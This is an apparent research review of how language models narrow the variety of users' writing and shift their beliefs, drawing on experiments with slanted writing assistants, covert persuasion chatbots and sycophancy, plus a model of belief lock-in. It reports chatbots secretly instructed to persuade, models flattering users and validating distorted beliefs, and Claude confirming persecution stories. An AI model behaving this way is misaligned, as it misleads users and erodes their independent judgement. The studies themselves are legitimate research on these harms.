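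Variety scores also rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the biggest jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is evidence against the idea that each generation must be narrower than the last, as would happen if collapse from machine-written data outweighed everything else.

The score counts false claims as well as true ones, so part of the web's higher score may come from errors that a good model leaves out. For a question with one right answer, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, the ideal diversity is 1. The comparison is also about what many people would see together. Someone who reads only the first search result may learn less than someone who reads one chatbot answer. But a million people who each read one page won't all read the same one, so some will know things that others don't.

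Whose knowledge the models leave out also matters. The team compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models drew on a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones, and the reverse was not true for any country. The questions were in English, so a Brazilian asking in Portuguese might get a different selection. Text from search results also helped some topics more than others. Topics from the United States were among those that gained most, probably because the team had searched from there.

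None of these studies shows that people's views have converged. An answer can list claims from both sides of a dispute without changing the reader's opinion, and testing whether models change what their users believe requires experiments that ask people before and after. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that convergence could affect even people who never use a model. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati explains that a person whose colleagues all reason and write in a certain way would feel pressure to do the same to seem credible. Their 2026 paper is an opinion paper, and this pressure is plausible but has not been measured so far.

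### Why the answers converge

Different developers train their models on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* points to shared datasets derived from Common Crawl, and adds that most models have similar designs, learn by predicting the next token and go through similar preference training. Two models trained on the same gardening forums will have learned the same tips.

Shared training data explains why models resemble each other, but not why each one is less varied than the people it learned from. That narrowing comes from what happens after pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, so the writing of people who used a freshly pre-trained model would, taken together, be about as varied as that of the original authors. Sourati and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to models learning to generate the most likely continuation.

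One cause is the temperature, a setting for how random a model's choices are. If an option has probability *p*, then at temperature *T* the model picks it with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model picks a plot in a single choice, with a probability of 28% for one plot and 8% for each of nine others. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so the most likely plot rises to 58% and the others fall to under 5% each. The chance that two users get the same plot rises from 14% to 35%.

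Preference training has the same effect if raters have a taste for the familiar. As in the sycophancy example, training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/*λ*), where *λ* is the penalty weight. If the score goes up by *a* for each unit of ln *p*, the new probabilities are proportional to

*p* × e^(*a* ln *p* / *λ*) = *p*^(1 + *a*/*λ*).

When *a* equals *λ*, this squares the probabilities, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. When *λ* is small, a slight preference for the usual plots is enough, even if the raters don't dislike unusual ones. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Murthy, Ullman and Hu, which found that this kind of further training reduces the variety of concepts in models' answers.

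Model size also seems to contribute. Wright and colleagues found that small models gave the most varied claims, followed by medium-sized and then large ones. They suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so draw on the same passages each time a topic comes up. If so, the most factually accurate models may also be the most repetitive.

Vague prompts make this similarity worse. People writing alone draw on their own childhood, job and neighborhood. A request for "a short story" includes none of those details, so the model fills in typical ones, and it fills in the same ones for the next person who asks.

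### Whether people resist sounding like a machine

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, doubts that culture will become more uniform. According to 刘's summary of his argument, globalisation has reduced some large-scale variety, such as the number of languages, but new small-scale cultures keep appearing. People want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Many already avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. The Pew Research Center's count of AI-typical words on new web pages has barely risen since early 2024, which fits this account, although developers may also have trained the words out of their models.

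Avoiding "delve" changes a story's wording, which Jo and Raghavan's participants found easy to restore, but not its plot. A writer could remove every phrase that sounds artificial and still submit a story with the same outline as thousands of others, and neither the writer nor the reader could tell. Avoiding such phrases may therefore make it harder to detect when ideas have converged.

Jo and Raghavan tested a stronger motive by promising half their participants a bonus for being among the most original and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people with AI, those competing on originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. Their stories were also more varied, but not significantly. In the pitch task, the typical participant in the originality group copied 67% of their three-word sequences from the AI, compared with 87% in the quality group. Even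 so, the originality group's writing was less varied than that of people without AI, and it scored somewhat lower for technical quality.

In the story task, people competing on originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, but their stories weren't correspondingly more varied. People who copied little from the AI wrote stories about as varied as those written without it, though they may have been more independent writers to begin with. Participants with more experience of AI copied more. If that holds generally, familiarity with AI won't solve the problem, and these experiments may understate how alike people's writing will become as they get used to the tools.

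This makes Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. A novelist competing for readers has a reason to depart from the model's plot, but someone writing a cover letter or an allotment newsletter has less reason to, because they mostly want to get it finished.

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI pulls its users towards the average but expects this to be only the first stage. In this theory, once knowledge in each field takes a more standard form, people can combine knowledge from different fields more easily, and variety rises again. That has happened with other standards, such as musical notation. This is still a theory, and the measurements so far cover only the first few years, when it also predicts that variety will fall.

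### Training and prompting for variety

The simplest remedy is to ask models for more original ideas. Wenger and Kenett told models to be imaginative, and in a stronger version offered them $200 for the top score on a creativity test. The distance between different models' lists of unusual uses rose from 0.459 to 0.503 with the first instruction and to 0.576 with the second, which alone closed about 40% of the gap with people. Even telling models to be bland and unoriginal raised the distance to 0.492. Apparently almost any departure from the default instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", makes different models' answers slightly less alike.

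Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied, but according to PsyPost they soon turned into gibberish. A high temperature makes the model more likely to choose improbable words everywhere, including senseless ones, while a writer wants variety only in the plot.

Newer methods try to be more selective. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards good answers, so it doesn't push a model that has found one good answer to produce different ones. Liu describes DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), a 2025 framework that rewards answers for being good and for differing from one another. Researchers at Meta and MIT instead have the model identify the type of task, then choose an instruction that suits it. For an algebra problem, the instruction might ask for several methods of solution. This approach widened the range of methods without lowering quality.

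Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani want developers to train on more varied human writing, and they insist that the variety reflect real differences between people, not added randomness. Models with search results scored higher, which showed that live search already supplies some of this variety. But Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on people continuing to write the pages. If the pages are machine-written, the search results will repeat the model's own typical answers.

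In principle, a model could make its users' ideas more varied than they would have been without it. If it offered half of the writers in the opening example ten plots that none of them would have thought of, each equally often, twenty plots would be in circulation and the chance of a match would fall to 5%. According to 刘, De Rooij similarly notes that AI combined with evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the promising ones, has produced algorithms and game strategies that nobody had imagined. In those tasks, unlike in writing a short story, a program can check each candidate.

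## Whether models change what their users believe, and in which direction

Suppose a gardener who believes that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce discusses slugs with a chatbot every spring for five years. If Matthews and Williams are right that models spread expert opinion, the gardener's view will move towards that of slug researchers. If the model is biased towards slug pellets, perhaps because its developer sells them, the gardener's view will move towards using pellets. If the model is sycophantic, the gardener will believe in coffee grounds more firmly than before.

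Nobody has followed users for five years. Shorter experiments have found shifts in all of these directions, depending on how researchers set up the model. Researchers often report the size of a shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to a point beyond about 64% of its members.

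### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

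People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on what people wrote. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions, and it still affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing. Posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, so it didn't seem to persuade people gradually by argument. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they write.

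Some of the same researchers tested other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In one, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools with an AI assistant biased in favour of the tests. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). The effect was weaker in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

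Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Jakesch's team had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with the assistant, so those who accepted none may have started out further from its position than the other participants.

In the other experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone didn't. Warning people about the slant beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

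These results support the prediction that users move towards a model's slant, but the researchers deliberately made the slant strong. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The surveys also came soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the changes in opinion lasted.

### Small biases that grow

A model can also learn a bias from the people who supply its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of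 the time.

The program exaggerated the bias because, when answers are noisy, guessing the more common answer matches more of them. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% of them are "more sad". A program that always says "more sad" matches 53% of them, while one that says it at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers of this kind, it said "more sad" every time. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

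New participants then judged faces, saw a partner's answer and decided whether to change their own. Over 300 rounds, those partnered with the biased program became more likely to answer "more sad" before seeing its answer, and they did so 61% of the time in the last block of rounds. Glickman and Sharot also tried human partners, and they misled some groups about whether their partner was a human or a program.

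| Partner | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed answer when partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI, described as human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Human, described as AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Believing that their partner was an AI made people much more willing to defer to it. The bias they learned depended more on the answers themselves than on this belief, and the answers were more biased when an AI had actually produced them.

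The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. A program that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about two points, and an accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

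Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the people in the images were white men. After looking at these images, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager from a set of six faces 38% of the time, up from 32%.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes an experiment in which recommendations strengthened or reversed people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the researchers had slanted the recommendations. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified images of tissue samples with a faulty AI made the same kind of error as the AI when they later worked without it.

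In most of these tasks, participants had little to rely on besides the AI's output. They had no firm opinion about a set of faces they saw for half a second, and nobody told them the right answer. A gardener who has lost lettuce to slugs for years has better reasons to resist a chatbot's advice about slugs.

### Chatbots that argue

People sometimes give up firm beliefs when a chatbot argues with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average fall of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such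 trials.

These conversations moved people towards expert opinion because the researchers had told the model to argue for it. The same technique also changes opinions on questions that experts don't agree on. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, supporters moved 0.42 standard deviations against it and opponents moved 0.22 towards it.

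*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Conversations dense with information were the most persuasive, but the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In all these trials, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues wanted to know how much a chatbot could change people's minds if it could argue only when the topic came up naturally. They built a platform much like ChatGPT, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their position on basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural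 opening. The rest used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

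The hidden effect only just reached statistical significance, and the one-point change in support did not. The main obstacle was that the topic rarely came up, even though the researchers paid participants to have ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

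Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the message reached, which is about a fifth of 0.36. The hidden arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably matters too, because the open conversation took place just before the final questions, while some hidden mentions were weeks old. Among participants whose conversations in the previous 24 hours had given the model a chance to bring up basic income, the hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099. That is suggestive at most, since people who discussed the economy that day may differ from the others.

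Hidden persuasion can work when the user has to engage with the topic. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it positively. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. The slant of the writing assistants was also hidden, and they moved opinion on standardised tests by about as many points as the open conversation did on basic income.

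A company that tried to make hidden persuasion stronger would risk losing users. People saw even the restrained version as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it.

### Chatbots that agree

Most chatbots have no instructions to argue with their users and are more likely to agree too readily. In a small test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to shift towards the user's view on questions of value without giving good reasons.

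Agreement can make people overconfident even if they reason well. Suppose a gardener is 60% sure that coffee grounds work and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time. The gardener's confidence should rise to 86% if the adviser agrees and fall to 27% if the adviser disagrees. A chatbot that agrees with everyone provides no evidence and should leave the gardener at 60%. But a gardener who mistakes the chatbot for an independent adviser will rise to 86%, and to 96% after asking again. A neighbour who began 60% sure that coffee grounds don't work would become just as certain of the opposite using the same chatbot.

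*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while the chatbot's validation made people enjoy the conversations.

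People also preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but called the challenging one highly biased. Jakesch and colleagues similarly found that users were less likely to notice the writing assistant's slant when it matched their own opinion. Only 10% of the people whose opinion the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted.

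Agreement also affects how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of actions people had taken or were considering. The models endorsed these actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Some descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Even when the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

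The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced they had been right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger when 1,605 other participants read replies about imagined conflicts. It made no difference whether the tone was warm or neutral, or whether people were told the reply came from a human.

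Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with critical ones, so part of the difference between the groups may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Still, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again, so developers who follow users' preferences have little reason to make their models less sycophantic.

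### DeliberationBench

A model with no instructions to take sides might inform its users, slant their views or flatter them, possibly all in one conversation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to measure whether the influence of such models is good. People disagree about which policy is right, so the researchers chose a procedure as their standard instead of testing whether models move people towards the right policy.

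That procedure is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey the citizens again.

Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for using deliberative polls as the standard. People who disagree about taxes may still accept that such a poll is a fair way to change one's mind about taxes. Participants hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss, so their new opinions are better informed. They also change their minds by weighing reasons, so they stay in charge of their own views. If a chatbot shifts opinion the way a deliberative poll does, that counts in the chatbot's favour.

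Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, benefits, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 US participants and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy discussions averaged about ten minutes.

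About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the typical answer moved by about one point, although some of that is probably because people's answers vary when they see a question twice. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the general political questions and the chatbot questions, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

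However, only the polls had brought people's answers closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, though the rise was not significantly larger than among people who had discussed travel. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is the reason but did not test for it.

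Comparing averages can hide this kind of difference. Suppose half of an allotment society rates a ban on slug pellets at 4 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 6. A deliberative poll might move the halves to 5.5 and 6.5, while a chatbot might leave the first half at 4 and move the second to 8. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but only the poll brings the halves closer together.

### Whether deliberative polls are a fair standard

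Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Finally, a model that gives people relevant information missing from the briefing materials could move them in a better direction than the poll did and get a worse score as a result.

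Different processes can also change opinions in the same direction. A chatbot could shift opinions to match a poll by explaining a policy well or by inventing statistics that support it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the underlying process may differ, and they advise developers not to train models to score well on the test.

The standard is therefore more useful for detecting suspicious influence than for confirming that influence is good. If a model moved users the opposite way from a poll on a question where its developer had money at stake, someone should investigate. A match is weaker evidence. For the models available in 2025, it suggests that their average influence wasn't arbitrary, and it fits the prediction that they move people towards informed opinion. The wider spread of answers is what we would expect if the models also reinforced some users' existing views.

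### Users who hand over their judgement

Experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change what a person believes, but not how often such conversations happen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, another copy of Claude read and classified the conversations.

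The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or let the model settle moral questions or make decisions that depend on the user's own values. They don't count all deference as harmful, because someone who follows a doctor's advice or satellite navigation may be acting exactly as they want to.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

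In some conversations, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came back for more. In others, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. The most common way of distorting beliefs was validating what the user already thought, and the second most common was giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. The beliefs at stake were most often about what other people thought or felt. For example, a person who wants to know whether an absent partner is a narcissist can easily get a confident answer from a chatbot that has heard only one side.

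Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory. In about one in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These counts probably miss cases, because many people who regret such a message never mention it to the chatbot.

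Some of the flagged conversations may also be false alarms. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. When a category contains fewer than one conversation in a thousand, misclassifying even a small share of ordinary conversations could account for much of its total. The differences between subjects are large, so they are more reliable than the exact rates.

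Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. Training on these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common, although some of these users may have wanted someone else to decide.

### Which conditions lead where

The instructions given to a model have the clearest effect on which way its users' beliefs move. Researchers have used them to move people towards or away from supporting basic income, and to make a writing assistant praise or criticise social media. Without such instructions, the direction probably depends largely on whether the user reveals an opinion. A gardener who asks what keeps slugs off lettuce will probably get the usual advice, while one who writes "coffee grounds work, don't they?" invites the model to agree.

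The effect on users' beliefs also depends on the kind of question. A model can report evidence about slug remedies and vaccines, which may be why chatbot fact-checks have improved the accuracy of people's beliefs. In a dispute between friends, the user is often the only source of evidence, so the model has little basis for disagreeing. This may be one reason the worrying Claude conversations cluster around relationships.

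For a chatbot to influence what someone believes about a subject, the subject also has to come up. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a recommendation on how to vote. Political persuasion through chatbots may therefore be less common than its success in experiments suggests. People do, however, ask about their health and relationships on their own initiative.

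### What years of use might add

The effect of years of use depends on how quickly each shift fades, which short experiments measure poorly. In the side experiment on social media, 60% of the shift remained after three weeks. If a chatbot repeated the same push every three weeks and the effect kept fading at that rate, the total would level off at about 0.42 standard deviations, two and a half times the effect of one conversation. If the remaining 60% were permanent and each push added to the last, the total would pass 1.7 standard deviations within a year. One follow-up measurement isn't enough to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

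Velez and colleagues measured opinions every week and found no sign that hidden persuasion was building up. But few participants encountered the arguments more than a couple of times, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when someone discusses a subject with a chatbot every day.

Researchers also choose which chatbot each participant uses in an experiment. In everyday use, someone who dislikes being challenged can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, and people prefer agreeable chatbots when they have the choice. Over several years, this could strengthen users' existing beliefs more than experiments with assigned chatbots would show. Users could also become warier as they catch more of a chatbot's mistakes.

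Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know whether this was because the models had changed, people had come to trust them more, or different people were sending ratings.

Most trials also can't detect influence that spreads from users to other people. If a gardener learns from a chatbot that coffee grounds work and tells the allotment society, neighbours in the comparison group will start to believe it too. The difference between the groups then shrinks, although the chatbot has influenced more people. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole allotment societies, schools or towns to different chatbots, but they would need many more participants and years of follow-up.

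## Whether the whole loop has been observed

Researchers have good evidence that models learn from what people write, and that people pick up words and opinions from models. Evidence for each step doesn't establish the whole loop, because an influence can weaken at every step until almost nothing returns to where it started.

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of its users who recommend coffee grounds by 10 percentage points. If a quarter of the gardeners who post online use the chatbot, the share among new posts rises by 2.5 points. If new posts make up a fifth of the gardening text in the next training set, the share there rises by half a point. The next model passes on a twentieth of the original effect, and the one after that a four-hundredth. Every link in the loop exists, but the loop adds only about 5% to the original effect. The effect would keep growing only if the fractions passed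 on at each link multiplied to more than one.

Existing studies also measure different things in different people, and researchers often choose a model's slant themselves instead of letting it learn one from users. Observing the loop would require following a single belief or habit from people into a model, back to people, and into the next model. Glickman and Sharot came close with their experiment on judging faces, but they did not train a second program on what their later participants said. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote in June 2026 that the full circuit, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the systems that made it similar, "remains unstudied".

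### A model of lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a loop could entrench a false belief. In their mathematical model, a language model and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same number, such as the percentage of slugs that coffee grounds keep away. Each round, the language model and each user take a new measurement with some random error and average it with their own earlier ones to get a private estimate.

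Each user also forms a combined estimate from their private estimate and the language model's latest combined estimate. The language model forms its own from its private estimate and the combined estimates of all the users. More precise estimates get more weight, but the language model discounts each user's estimate by multiplying its stated precision by a trust value, λ1, and users discount the language model's estimate in the same way with λ2. A trust value of 1 leaves the stated precision unchanged, and 0.2 reduces it to a fifth.

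The trouble is that the language model's estimate already contains the users' earlier estimates. Users treat it as independent evidence, become more confident and report that confidence back, and the language model counts it again. Every two rounds, this multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2.

With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 4, so the weight of early errors roughly doubles each round. After 20 rounds it has grown about a millionfold, while each user has only 20 measurements of their own to counter it. When the product is below 1, the influence of the repeated evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at a product of 0.9 and 15 at 1.1. The runs at 0.9 converged on the truth, and every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

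### What the proof establishes

The theorem, as printed, states that users' private estimates fail to reach the truth. That can't be right, because a private estimate is a plain average of independent measurements, which gets steadily closer to the truth. The proof is about the combined estimate, and for that the conclusion holds. (One step makes later measurements lose influence too quickly, but correcting it doesn't change the result.)

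The proof shows that the error never disappears, but not that it is large. Solving the equations for 100 users with trust values of 0.2 typically gives a final error less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. This is about as accurate as pooling one or two measurements from each user. The users end up with beliefs that are nearly right, but they become far too confident in them and learn nothing from later evidence.

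Lock-in does more damage when early errors have a common source. If everyone's first measurement were wrong by the same amount, perhaps because they had all followed the same gardening column, around half of that error would remain permanently. Without the loop, the error would fade as new measurements came in.

### Whether people discount repetition

The users in this model never realise that they are hearing their own opinions again. They could avoid this by telling the language model their measurements instead of their conclusions. "I counted seven slugs with coffee grounds and eight without" is new evidence, while "coffee grounds work" may only repeat the language model's own advice. If users reported only their measurements, the combined estimates would approach the truth at any level of trust.

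Qiu and colleagues call their condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 users both trust values need only exceed 0.1. The condition seems even easier to meet with more users, but they acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the language model gave all 100 users together only the weight of one fully trusted person, λ1 would be 0.01. With λ2 at 0.2, the product of the two trust values and the number of users would be 0.2, below the threshold of 1. Under the same assumption, it would still be 0.2 with a billion users. Nobody has measured either trust value for a real chatbot, and it isn't clear how to, because training on text doesn't record how sure each writer was.

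Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that varies between users and over time, but only if it changes slowly and the overall product stays above 1. Under their equations, if both trust values fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the product would be 0.25 and the inflated weight would halve each round, so 20 rounds of lock-in would take about 20 rounds to undo. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it can be reversed if trust falls far enough.

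But users might not lose that trust quickly. If the final error is as small as in the example, a user would need well over a hundred measurements of their own to notice it.

### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views: whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

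The simulated people believed that the authority was an expert, but its opinions came from them. In each round, they consulted it and restated their beliefs, and another model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's beliefs converged near one end of the scale. The average score for opinions about Ginsburg rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9.

The instructions help explain this result. The prompt told the simulated people to state their belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance, and not say "it's a complex issue". The authority had to choose whichever existing belief suited it best, and no new evidence arrived. Comparing this group with one whose authority learned nothing from its members would show how much of the convergence came from the loop.

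Simulated people are also poor stand-ins for real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions too often, changed their stated beliefs more often but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models reproduce the direction of several human responses to information, but often not their size. A simulation of lock-in depends on that size, because a small difference in how strongly people respond determines whether an error fades or grows.

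### A year of conversations with ChatGPT's models

The most direct evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues asked whether the range of ideas in users' own messages narrowed over time, and whether it narrowed faster after the site switched to a new version of a model.

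They removed 97,809 conversations that mostly looked like automated use. They then had a model list the concepts in the remaining conversations and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, grouping similar concepts into clusters and small clusters into larger ones. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

To measure variety, they drew pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster containing both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *C* the number in that cluster,

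diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*C*) / log *T*.

The diversity score is 0 for identical concepts and 1 for unrelated ones. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster always held 1,000 concepts.

On value-laden topics, the diversity of messages to GPT-4 fell over the year, while the diversity of messages to GPT-3.5 rose. Both trends were statistically significant. At all three version switches with enough data, the trend on the main measure turned downwards. But at the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and the estimated change in one of those four was upwards.

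Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether the turns came from a change in who was using the site. Diversity fell after version switches on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall on the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07). The six measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tests would be.

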